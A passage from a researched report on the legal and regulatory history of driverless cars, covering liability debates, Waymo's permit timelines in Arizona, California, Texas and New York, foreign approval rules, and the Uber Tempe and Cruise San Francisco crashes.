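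Smith saw fewer problems in federal safety standards, where only a rule about emergency flashers looked like a possible obstacle. State traffic codes were less clear, because legislators had written them for licensed humans with human judgement. New York required drivers to keep one hand on the wheel, although Smith noted that it did not require them to steer with it. Lorries driving in a tight convoy could break rules on following distance. Every state also requires drivers to be "reasonable" or "prudent" in some form, and courts apply those words afterwards to a decision made in the moment. The designer of an automated car makes that decision long before the trip, and Smith could not say how a court would judge it.

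Cowen and Smith agreed that the codes assumed a human driver. They disagreed about whether that assumption amounted to a ban, and Smith, who thought it did not, had the better evidence. Google had been testing in California since 2009, according to *Who's Behind the Wheel?* (McAlarney, 2012), and its cars covered more than 100,000 miles before the company announced the project in 2010. Bernard Lu, senior counsel at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, agreed with Google that the tests were legal. Nextgov's *Why Driverless Cars Are 'Probably' Legal* (2013) reported that by March 2013 Cowen's blog was directing readers to Smith's paper.

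Lu's reason, however, was that a human could override the car's errors, which doesn't apply to a car with no one in the driver's seat. Smith said in Stanford CIS's *When Regulating Self-Driving Cars, Who’s at the Wheel?* that a state that wanted such cars might well conclude that its laws already allowed them, while a resistant state would probably conclude the opposite. A company about to spend heavily on a service might reasonably want more legal certainty.

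Smith also objected to the idea that the law was what held driverless cars back. In a 2013 radio interview, recounted in Robohub's *Deploying automated vehicles*, a reporter said that driverless cars were possible "right here and now". Smith answered that nobody had designed the research cars to drive unsupervised in a full range of conditions at a reasonable level of risk, or shown that they could.

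### What Nevada and California settled

If Smith was right, the states that "legalised" driverless cars in 2011 and 2012 were regulating something already lawful. Nevada's 2011 law, AB 511, required the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to write rules for testing and operating the cars, including safety standards and insurance requirements. Pinto counted only 12 relevant lines in the law, in a 2012 paper excerpted in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*. Legislators left the amount and form of insurance to the department and did not address who would be liable after a crash. Calo found the law's definition of an autonomous vehicle circular.

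Nevada required a special registration for both the car and its operator. Neighboring Arizona, where a similar bill had failed, required neither. Somebody who believed Cowen would have gone to Nevada for permission. In Stanford CIS's *As self-driving cars come to more states, regulators take a back seat*, Smith said that rules become "more onerous" once a state adopts a specific legal framework, so somebody who believed him might have preferred Arizona.

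California's SB 1298, which Brown signed at Google, was longer and stricter. *Driverless Cars Legalized In California*, from the free-market think tank CEI, criticized the law for requiring a licensed driver behind the wheel and for deferring to federal regulations that had not yet been written.

Someone at the signing asked who would get the ticket if a self-driving car ran a red light. "I don't know — whoever owns the car, I would think," Brown said, according to WGBH's *Calif Greenlights Self Driving Cars but Legal Kinks Linger* (2012). "That will be the easiest thing to work out." According to Consumer Watchdog, Brin answered that self-driving cars do not run red lights.

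Under California's scheme, a self-driving car always has a human operator, who is legally responsible even when not in the car, according to a longer extract from the same radio story in *Notes on Autonomous Cars*. Smith pointed out that someone who is drunk and lets the car do all the driving is therefore still its operator and subject to the law on drink-driving.

Brown was right that the fine is easy to assign, since legislators can name a person to pay it. Penalty points are harder. Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had consulted for teams building the cars, noted in *Anatomy of a Robocar Accident* that the carmaker can reimburse a fine but cannot take the points, so people might avoid a car that could lose them their licence. Templeton, who is not a lawyer, also pointed out that naming a "driver" for the traffic code does not decide who compensates the injured. If the car that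 ran the light also hit a cyclist, neither state's law settled whether the operator, the carmaker or the company that wrote the software had to pay.

### Could safer cars cost their makers more?

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, identified the problem before any state had passed a law on driverless cars. In *Liability and Regulation of Autonomous Vehicle Technologies*, Kalra, Anderson and Wachs (2009) expected drivers and insurers to welcome automation because fewer crashes mean cheaper insurance. But as the car takes over the driving, responsibility for crashes moves from the driver to the manufacturer. A company might therefore delay a product that would save lives, because its accounts would include the cost of lawsuits but not the value of the lives saved. RAND raised the concern again in a 2014 guide for policymakers.

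The legal scholars Gary Marchant and Rachel Lindor thought that driverless cars would not be legally viable if they crashed more often than ordinary cars, but that a better safety record might not protect their makers from liability either. Their 2012 paper, *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, cited a federal study of 5,471 crashes, in which driver factors were the primary cause of 5,096 and vehicle problems of only 130. Without a driver, most of the remaining crashes will be ones in which the system failed or met a situation its programmers had not prepared it for.

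Suppose automation prevented 90% of those crashes, leaving about 547. If courts blamed the maker for half, it would be liable for about 270, roughly double the 130 previously attributed to the vehicle. If courts blamed it for all of them, crashes would have to fall by almost 98% to keep the maker's total at 130. These figures are only illustrative, since the federal study recorded causes and not lawsuits, but they show how crashes could fall by 90% while the manufacturer's liability grew.

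Marchant and Lindor expected most claims to be about design, because modern factories make few manufacturing errors in software and a company can fairly easily meet its duty to warn. They thought plaintiffs would usually sue the carmaker rather than the programmer or the supplier of a sensor, because the carmaker is responsible for the finished product and has the most money.

Lawyers had precedents for blaming the manufacturer and for blaming the operator. Drivers had brought dozens of suits over cruise control, often successfully. An Oregon jury awarded $375,000 to one plaintiff whose car allegedly accelerated when the driver pressed the brake. In a 1949 case over a collision caused by a plane on autopilot, however, a federal court in Ohio blamed the pilot for not keeping a lookout. That reasoning would help the maker of a car supervised by a driver, but not the maker of a car that carries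 only passengers.

Both papers discuss ways to protect manufacturers. Courts could weigh the overall safety benefit when deciding whether a design was defective, though Kalra and colleagues admitted that it was hard to say which costs and benefits should count. Federal standards could override state lawsuits. That would give manufacturers one set of rules, but it would also rely on a single agency to get them right and close the courts to some injured people.

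### Templeton's reply

Templeton called "who will be liable?" a largely unimportant question. In January 2012, after a conference at Santa Clara University, he wrote in Brad Ideas' *SCU conference on legal issues of robocars* that car buyers always pay for crashes in the end. They now pay through insurance premiums. If the maker becomes liable, it will insure itself and raise the price of the car, so buyers will still pay. The total cost is what matters, and it depends on the number of crashes and the cost of each.

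If the drivers of 10,000 cars cause 300 crashes a year at $10,000 each, the crashes cost $3 million a year, or $300 a car. In Templeton's own example, a driverless car crashes a third as often, but each crash costs four times as much because every case goes to trial.

| Case | Claims a year | Cost of each | Cost per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| People drive | 300 | $10,000 | $300 |
| Cars drive, cost per crash unchanged | 100 | $10,000 | $100 |
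| Cars drive, cost per crash triples | 100 | $30,000 | $300 |
| Cars drive, cost per crash quadruples | 100 | $40,000 | $400 |
| Cost per crash doubles, and 50 single-car crashes now lead to claims | 150 | $20,000 | $300 |

With a third of the crashes, the buyer saves money unless the cost per crash more than triples. That margin may be thinner than it looks because, as Templeton recognised, some claims would be new. A sleepy driver who hits a tree today usually has nobody to sue, but a passenger whose driverless car hits a tree does. With 50 such claims, as in the last row, doubling the cost per crash would eliminate the saving. Society is no worse off, because somebody was already bearing the cost of those injuries, but the price of the car now includes it.

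Templeton gave several reasons why each crash might cost more. Juries may fear robots, and an angry jury can add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. People "would rather be killed by drunks", he wrote. Engineers will also fix each fault after it causes a crash, so the next crash will have a different cause and lawyers will have to examine the software again. On the other hand, the car's recordings should make fault easy to establish, and a maker that knows it was in the wrong can offer to settle quickly.

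The argument works best if the maker can predict what crashes will cost it. If it adds $1,200 to the price of each car to cover 12 years of crashes at $100 a year, and the cost per crash then quadruples, it is short by $3,600 a car. That is $36 million on 10,000 cars sold, and it cannot go back to the buyers for more. Templeton suggested annual or per-mile charges because he thought buyers would irrationally prefer a $25,000 car with $800 a year of insurance to a $30,000 car with insurance included. Such charges would also let a maker raise its price after a bad verdict, as a robotaxi company can by raising fares.

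Local insurance law could also be an obstacle. California's Proposition 103 requires insurers to give a driver's record, annual mileage and years of experience more weight than the type of car when setting premiums. Templeton feared that a bad driver who bought a driverless car to be safer would still pay a bad driver's premium.

### Could existing law cope?

In a 2014 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, John Villasenor argued that courts could handle driverless-car cases through familiar claims for defects and negligence, without broad new liability statutes. His hypothetical examples included a manufacturer that accidentally ships a car with prototype braking software and one that tests automatic brakes only on dry roads.

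His one narrow exception was that a carmaker should not be liable for defects in a self-driving system that another company installs in its car after sale. The manufacturers had asked for this in California.

Villasenor's Brookings paper also used experience with earlier safety systems. Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, had saved more than 2,200 lives in three years without raising questions the courts could not resolve. One Volvo model with automatic low-speed braking had 33% fewer insurance claims for injuries to others. This is good evidence that automation reduces claims, but a driver was still responsible for each of those cars, so it does not test Marchant and Lindor's prediction about cars without drivers.

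Villasenor's main point does not quite answer Marchant and Lindor's either. A court can resolve a case well and still leave the manufacturer with a bill so large that it regrets selling the car. Villasenor expected liability to push manufacturers towards safer designs, whereas Marchant and Lindor feared it would drive them out of the market. Marchant still held this view in 2020, when he and Bazzi wrote in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* that manufacturers were "rightfully concerned".

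In 2012, Marchant and Lindor found no reported injury lawsuit over an autonomous vehicle, so they reasoned from cruise control, autopilots and factory robots. Two years later, the engineers who ranked liability as the hardest barrier to driverless cars had little more evidence about what a driverless crash would cost.

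## How long did driverless cars wait for permission in each place?

Delays caused by permits are easier to date than delays caused by fear of lawsuits, because permit offices keep dated records. We can use them to compare Waymo's progress in states with very different rules. Arizona required little more than a written statement, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020. California required approval from two agencies, and Waymo could not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until August 2023. Waymo has no commercial service in New York.

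### Arizona

Governor Doug Ducey issued Arizona's first order on self-driving cars in 2015, according to the official timeline in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. In December 2016, the department advertised the lack of rules, telling Uber and other companies that there were "no special permits or licensing required" for testing, as Phoenix New Times later reported.

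Waymo began letting passengers around Phoenix hail its test cars in April 2017. To charge them, it needed the ordinary ride-hailing permit that Uber needs. It applied on 12 January 2018 and had it on 24 January, according to Roads & Bridges' *Waymo to launch ride-hailing service with autonomous vehicles* (2018).

Ducey tightened the rules that March, and legislators passed a law with similar terms in 2021. Before running a car with nobody in it, a company must give the state a plan for how police should deal with the car. According to the Arizona State Senate's summary, the company must also state in writing that the car obeys traffic law, meets federal standards, reaches a safe state if its driving system fails, and is registered and insured. ADOT can order a company to stop, but the company does not have to wait for ADOT to approve the car.

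Waymo still moved slowly in Arizona. In the summer of 2019, it began offering rides without a safety driver to a few hundred chosen customers, who had to sign nondisclosure agreements, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020). Before it opened the driverless service to the general public on 8 October 2020, only 5% to 10% of its rides that year were fully driverless (Waymo, 2020).

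That was 32 months after the state let Waymo charge for rides. Waymo needed no further approval from Arizona, so the law cannot explain the gap. The pandemic, which interrupted rides in 2020, explains a few months of it. For most of the rest, Waymo apparently did not yet trust the cars enough to run them without staff inside.

### What California's two agencies approve

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in it and charge them.

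A company that wants to offer its cars commercially starts with the DMV. It has to name the conditions in which the car is designed to work: the streets, speeds, hours and weather. California DMV (2021) listed the other requirements when it issued such permits to Waymo and Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The company must:

- show that the car can detect and respond to traffic situations as the vehicle code requires;
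- meet federal vehicle standards or hold an exemption from them;
- certify that it has tested the car and is satisfied that it is safe;
- give police and firefighters a plan for dealing with the car;
- provide insurance or a bond of $5 million.

The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The limits can vary widely between companies. In September 2021, the DMV allowed Waymo to drive on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog, but allowed Cruise to drive only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., at no more than 30 mph.

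The company then applies to the CPUC, which reviews passenger safety and leaves the driving to the DMV. The main document is a passenger safety plan, which must explain how riders will find the right car, how they will reach a person during the trip, what happens if somebody outside the car threatens them, and how all of this works for passengers who are blind or use a wheelchair. The CPUC requires separate permissions for paid and free rides, and for cars with and without a safety driver, so Waymo got its permissions one at a time.

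| Date | Agency | What Waymo could now do |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DMV | Test with a driver at the wheel |
| October 2018 | DMV | Test with nobody at the wheel |
| 30 September 2021 | DMV | Use the cars commercially in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties |
| 28 February 2022 | CPUC | Charge passengers, with a safety driver in the car |
| November 2022 | CPUC | Carry passengers free, with nobody at the wheel |
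| 10 August 2023 | CPUC | Charge passengers, with nobody at the wheel |

The law that Brown signed in 2012 gave the California DMV until the start of 2015 to write the rules. According to the DMV's dated history, the department published a first draft for driverless cars in December 2015, revised it repeatedly, and began taking applications on 2 April 2018, 39 months after the deadline. No company could legally test an empty car on California's roads until then. The delay probably made little difference to Waymo's customers, because Waymo did not carry passengers without a safety driver in Arizona until 2019 either.

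### The vote of August 2023

The CPUC's vote on 10 August 2023 let Waymo charge passengers for rides around San Francisco at any hour with nobody at the wheel (CPUC, 2023). Waymo could already give such rides for free, and it could charge for rides with an employee at the wheel.

Waymo had applied on 12 December 2022. Objections were due by 2 January, but the CPUC extended the deadline to 30 January, partly because San Francisco's transport agencies asked for more time. The city then objected that Waymo had not tested enough without drivers and that the public could not see the data. It wanted the cars kept out of downtown and off the streets at peak hours, and the fleet expanded only in fixed steps. It had records of driverless cars blocking traffic, but conceded that most of them were not Waymo's. Los Angeles's transport department and an association of transit operators also raised concerns,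 while 38 organisations and politicians wrote in support.

CPUC's *Resolution TL-19144* (2023) explains why San Francisco's protest failed. The commission had set the requirements for driverless service in a 2020 decision, and its procedure does not allow an objector to reopen a settled decision or to rely purely on policy arguments. Staff therefore treated the city's protest as a comment. They checked that Waymo's application was complete and its safety plan reasonable, and recommended approval. The commissioners agreed by three votes to one, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). Six days later, San Francisco asked the CPUC to suspend the permit, and in September it asked for a rehearing. Waymo kept its permit, but Cruise, which had won the same permission on the same day as Waymo, lost its driverless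 permits that autumn after a serious crash.

The CPUC approved Waymo's service 679 days after the DMV issued Waymo's permit. Waymo waited 438 of those days before applying to the CPUC, although the rules required only 30 days of driving in California first. Cruise applied 36 days after getting its DMV permit. The CPUC took 241 days to approve Waymo's service and 209 to approve Cruise's limited late-night service.

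### The expansions, and the 266 days of 2025–26

When Waymo wants to enter a new part of California, the DMV approves the area and the CPUC then reviews an updated passenger safety plan. Commission staff can approve the plan without a vote because they only check it against the 2020 decision. The dates are in CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

| New area | DMV approved | Waymo applied to the CPUC | CPUC approved | Days from DMV to application | Days from application to approval |
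|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 11 January 2024 | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 8 | 42 |
| San José and nearby | 17 March 2025 | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 9 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California | 21 November 2025 | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 68 | 198 |

Opposition does not explain the differences well. In 2024, two local governments, two transport agencies and a taxi drivers' group protested Waymo's application, but Waymo got approval in six weeks (CPUC, 2024). The protesters then asked the commissioners to review the staff's decision, which stayed in force during the review, and the commissioners confirmed it that June. The San José application drew no protests and took 12 days longer (CPUC, 2025).

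Waymo's latest request was larger, covering a new vehicle, the Ojai, as well as Sacramento and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. San Diego's public transport agency and its taxicab committee protested. The agency feared that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys, as Waymo's cars had blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut in December 2025 knocked out the traffic signals. It also argued that Waymo would hurt the taxi trade and that cities should have a say. Staff rejected these objections as an attempt to reopen the 2020 decision, in which the commission had refused to give cities a veto.

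The protest period closed in February, and Waymo replied within a week. On 1 May, 93 days after the application, staff asked Waymo for more detail on how it stops children riding alone and how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo answered in 14 days. Staff then allowed a short period for objections, received none, and approved the plan on 14 August, 78 days after the objection period closed. The San Diego agency's protest had failed on procedural grounds, but one of the staff's questions covered the same kind of breakdown the agency had complained about. Staff review took up most of the 198 days, and staff did not explain in the published decision why it took so much longer than before.

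How much the wait affected passengers depends on whether Waymo was ready to operate. *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that the company planned to open San Diego within weeks but was still validating its technology in Sacramento. Waymo had also just ended a self-imposed six-week pause on freeway driving, after videos showed its cars driving badly in construction zones. It opened San Diego on 1 September, 18 days after the approval and the same day as Denver and Tampa. Florida has no permit comparable to the CPUC's, so the shared date suggests that Waymo's own rollout plan mattered too. The wait probably delayed service for some riders in San Diego, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, but probably not for anyone in Sacramento.

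New companies now face more steps. On 28 April 2026, after 20 months of drafts, California adopted rules that require 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and 50,000 without one before a maker of ordinary-sized cars can apply to deploy them. Makers must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle, software and operations are safe (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The CPUC's separate requirements did not change, the law firm Covington (2026) noted. The mileage requirement would be a real burden for a start-up with three cars but is trivial for Waymo, which drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the autumn of 2025, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*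 (2026).

### Waymo's present scale

After the three September openings, Waymo's driverless cars carried passengers in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces Bloomberg's estimates.

| City | Driverless service | Cars, September 2026 | Area, sq km |
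|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Open to the public from October 2020 | Over 500 | Over 900 |
| San Francisco | Paid rides from August 2023 | Over 1,200 | Over 860 |
| Los Angeles | Paid rides approved March 2024 | Over 900 | Over 310 |
| Austin | Open through Uber from March 2025 | Over 300 | Over 390 |
| New York | None | 0 | 0 |

More than half of Waymo's cars are in California, the state with the most paperwork. In September 2026 they completed 1,528,823 rides there, or about 357,000 a week, but nearly half the miles they drove carried no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The company then added almost 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, San Diego, the Bay Area, Nashville and Orlando within a week (Lambert, late October 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

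Waymo grew large in California despite a slow permit process. San Francisco and Los Angeles are large, rich markets, which makes a long application worthwhile. Once the state has approved an area, no city inside it can refuse the cars.

### New York, Boston and Washington

Opponents of driverless cars had an easier task in New York, where they only had to stop the legislature from changing a law that still assumes a person at the wheel. In California, they had to overturn the legislature's 2012 decision to legalise the cars.

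New York City gave Waymo a permit in 2025 to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn, each with a trained employee in the driver's seat. The permit did not allow Waymo to carry paying passengers or remove the employee, and doing so would have required a new state law. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a law that would have allowed a limited number of commercial robotaxis outside New York City. Companies would have had to apply to the state, meet its safety requirements and show local support. Taxi drivers and transport unions still opposed the proposal, expecting that their members would lose work. Hochul withdrew it in February because it lacked support in the legislature. Waymo's test permits lapsed on 31 March 2026.

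In June, *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026) reported that the mayor, the taxi lobby and labour unions were still keeping Waymo out of the city. In September, city officials confirmed that Tesla was testing its Cybercab there, a two-seat robotaxi that normally has no steering wheel. *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City* (Khalifeh, 2026) reported that the test cars had both a steering wheel and a person behind it. The city called the system "supervised". A company can therefore keep gaining experience in New York as long as a human driver remains responsible.

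Waymo also wanted to open in Washington, D.C., in 2026, but when it announced the plan, the District's law required a person in the driver's seat. Boston city councillors debated a similar requirement in 2025 after Waymo sent cars to map the city's streets. Neither city was among the 14 where Waymo carried passengers in driverless cars in September 2026.

By law, Waymo has no permit to apply for in these three cities, so no office had a pending application as the CPUC did, and the wait can't be measured in days.

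### Texas

Waymo's history began earlier in Texas than in Phoenix. In October 2015, when Texas had no law on self-driving cars, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a small Google prototype with a top speed of 25 mph. Waymo calls it the world's first ride in a self-driving car on public roads. In 2017, Texas passed a law that allowed cars without a human driver if they were insured, recorded their own data and could obey traffic law. It also barred cities from adding their own rules.

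Waymo nevertheless did not open a driverless service to the public in Austin until March 2025, nearly ten years after Mahan's ride. Texas had never barred the cars, but Waymo was not ready or preferred to start elsewhere. Texas and Arizona are the best evidence in the record that a place can remove almost every legal obstacle and still wait years for driverless cars.

Texas has since moved towards prior permission. Since 2026, under a 2025 law, companies have needed authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department to run commercial vehicles without a driver, and the department can withdraw it. The market kept growing after that. Waymo opened its San Antonio service to anyone with the app on 14 October, according to its *From the road* (2026), and Tesla launched the Cybercab in six Texas and Florida cities in early September.

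### Audi's Level 3 car

Private cars faced a different kind of rule. In Europe, a model needs type approval, meaning an authority must certify it against agreed technical rules before anyone can buy it. In July 2017, Audi presented an A8 saloon with a Level 3 traffic-jam feature for motorways, limited to 60 km/h. A few weeks earlier, Germany had changed its traffic law to let drivers of such cars turn their attention away from the road.

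Besides the traffic law, Audi needed approval under United Nations vehicle regulations, which did not allow a car to steer itself continuously at more than about 10 km/h without the driver in charge. No authority could certify the feature because no standard for it existed. Audi sold the A8 without the feature and gave up the plan in the spring of 2020. That June, a United Nations forum adopted a regulation for this kind of system.

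Mercedes-Benz got the first approval under the new regulation, in Germany in December 2021, and began selling its system in May 2022. The approval came four years and five months after Audi presented its system, which makes this one of the clearest cases of regulatory delay in the history of driverless cars. But the delay doesn't prove that Audi's system was ready, because no authority ever tested it, and Audi may also have worried about liability. Few people bought Level 3 cars once they could be sold, and BMW and Mercedes have both pulled back from Level 3.

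### Warning triangles for driverless trucks

Sometimes a single old rule holds up driverless trucks. When a heavy truck breaks down on an American road, federal law requires the driver to set out warning devices, usually reflective triangles, within ten minutes. One goes about ten feet from the truck and others about a hundred feet away, so a truck with nobody in it cannot comply.

In January 2023, Waymo and Aurora, the company Urmson went on to run, asked for an exemption to use flashing beacons on the cab instead of triangles. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which regulates trucking, took almost two years to answer. It refused in December 2024, saying the companies had not shown the beacons to be as safe as triangles. Aurora sued. It began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 without the exemption, and that October the agency granted it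 a temporary waiver to use the beacons.

The rule made driverless trucking more awkward because a company would have to get a person to a stranded truck within minutes, but it did not prevent the launch. Within weeks, Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat at the request of its truck supplier, Paccar, because the vehicles contained prototype parts.

California was much stricter. Until April 2026 it did not allow driverless vehicles above 10,000 pounds, and it now requires 500,000 test miles with a driver and another 500,000 without one. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee, only 100,000 miles of each type must be driven in the state, so a company can do most of the testing in Texas.

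### Federal standards written for steering wheels

Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards instead of seeking type approval, and NHTSA can order a recall if a certification is wrong. The standards do not forbid a computer to drive, so Waymo could legally put its equipment into ordinary Chrysler and Jaguar models.

Removing a car's controls creates a difficulty because some standards assumed that a person would be there to use them. The braking standard, for example, requires a brake that works by foot. In February 2016, NHTSA told Google that it was willing to treat the driving software as the "driver" under several standards, but that it could not remove the foot pedal requirement through interpretation and would have to rewrite the rules. In 2022 it rewrote the crash protection standards, which had described seating positions by reference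 to a steering wheel.

A company whose vehicle does not meet the standards can ask NHTSA for an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA granted the first one for an automated vehicle in 2020, to Nuro, for a delivery robot that carries no people. General Motors asked in January 2018 to build a car without a steering wheel, never received a usable answer, and abandoned both that design and its successor. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, received permission in August 2025 to demonstrate its own vehicle, which has no steering wheel. Because the permission covered only demonstrations, Zoox opened in Las Vegas with free rides. In San Francisco in 2023, companies could also carry passengers before they could charge them.

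In September 2017, the U.S. House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have raised the limit in stages to 100,000 vehicles a year, but the Senate never voted on its own version. In February 2026, a House subcommittee approved another bill of the same name with a limit of 90,000. The limit matters most to companies that need an exemption, because a maker that can certify a car without a steering wheel as compliant may build any number of them.

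### China and Germany

Chinese cities make many of the decisions about driverless permits themselves, under pilot programmes that the national government oversees. In August 2022, Wuhan and Chongqing allowed the technology company Baidu to charge for rides with no driver in the car within set districts, two months after the CPUC had let Cruise charge for its late-night driverless rides in San Francisco. National approval has been slower for cars that people buy. The industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, four years after Germany approved such cars, and limited their use to specified roads in Beijing and Chongqing.

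German law has allowed Level 4 vehicles since July 2021. A company needs an operating permit for the vehicle from the federal motor authority, approval of its service area from state authorities, and a human supervisor who can intervene remotely. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports that Waymo announced its plans five years after the law changed, starting with mapping and tests with specialist drivers at the wheel. In Arizona, about three and a half years passed between the first passenger rides and a driverless service for the public.

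## What happened to permits after a serious crash?

On 10 August 2023, the CPUC gave Cruise permission to charge for driverless rides all over San Francisco. Cruise lost it 75 days later, on 24 October, three weeks after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a street. A forecast that Cruise would have its permit by the end of 2023 would have seemed correct in August but turned out wrong. The forecasters of 2012 to 2017 who considered approval mostly treated it as an event with a single date, as Musk did when he allowed regulators about a year, which leaves out the possibility that officials later withdraw a permit.

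### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

In March 2018, Uber was testing its cars around Phoenix under the light rules that Arizona had advertised. On the night of 18 March, one of them, a Volvo SUV running Uber's own driving system, was travelling at 45 mph along an avenue in Tempe. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the avenue, well away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

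The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
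| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 | The system registered that a collision was imminent, too late to avoid it by braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looked up |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

Uber had designed the system to brake hard only if braking could prevent a crash. If braking could only make a crash less severe, the person in the driver's seat had to respond. Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two employees to one, which let it run more cars.

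The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and judged that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least to hit her more slowly. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

Uber stopped testing in every city the day after the crash. On 26 March, a week later, Governor Ducey suspended its testing in Arizona, where Uber kept about half of its 200 self-driving cars and employed hundreds of people (Lincoln Daily News, *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*). Ducey wrote to Uber's chief executive that the crash was "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Fortune, 2018). Uber had never needed a special permit for these tests, so a state can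 evidently stop a company within days even if it doesn't require permission in advance.

Arizona acted against Uber but left its rules for supervised tests largely unchanged. The order Ducey had signed 17 days before the crash set strict rules only for cars with nobody inside. The NTSB urged the state to make every tester submit a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review it before issuing a permit. Arizona had not set up such a process when the NTSB finished its report in November 2019.

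The criminal case took much longer than the suspension. Maricopa County's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to Yavapai County. Yavapai County's attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without explaining why, and recommended that experts determine what the person in the driver's seat should have been able to see. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

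Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona testing soon after the crash. Only the supervising employee was convicted of a crime, although the NTSB had attributed the crash partly to decisions by Uber's managers. Supervised operation had kept a person responsible for the car, and in this case that person also bore responsibility for the company's mistakes.

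Uber resumed testing after the suspension on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two employees in each car. It reran the crash in simulation with newer software and reported that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and missed Herzberg. In 2019 Toyota, its supplier Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $1 billion in Uber's self-driving unit. The deal valued the unit at $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), Toyota's law firm.

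Uber sold the unit to Aurora in December 2020, invested $400 million in Aurora and received 26% of the company, which the deal valued at $10 billion (Chapman and Hull, 2020, *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora*). The Associated Press, in a story carried by Transport Topics (2020), linked the sale to the pandemic, which had cut Uber's revenue and pushed it to slim down. The crash had stopped the programme's road testing for nine months and removed most of its range after that, but the sale came almost three years after the crash, and the pandemic may have mattered more.

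### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a person driving a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk in central San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi with nobody at the wheel. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and travelled about 20 feet at up to 7 mph before stopping again.

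Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one. A mapping error contributed, because the system failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

Cruise staff met the DMV the next morning. According to the California DMV's suspension order (2023), the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention the second movement. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise gave the CPUC the same incomplete account by telephone on 3 October and sent it the full video on 19 October, according to the CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023).

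Cruise's own account differs on one point. The law firm it hired, Quinn Emanuel, interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents. In the summary that Cruise published, the lawyers concluded that staff played, or tried to play, the whole 45-second video for officials, but that internet trouble probably disrupted playback in three meetings. More than 100 employees already knew about the drag. Nobody described it aloud to the officials, because the plan was to let the "video speak for itself" and answer questions afterwards. The lawyers found no proof that anyone meant to mislead regulators in those briefings, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards government.

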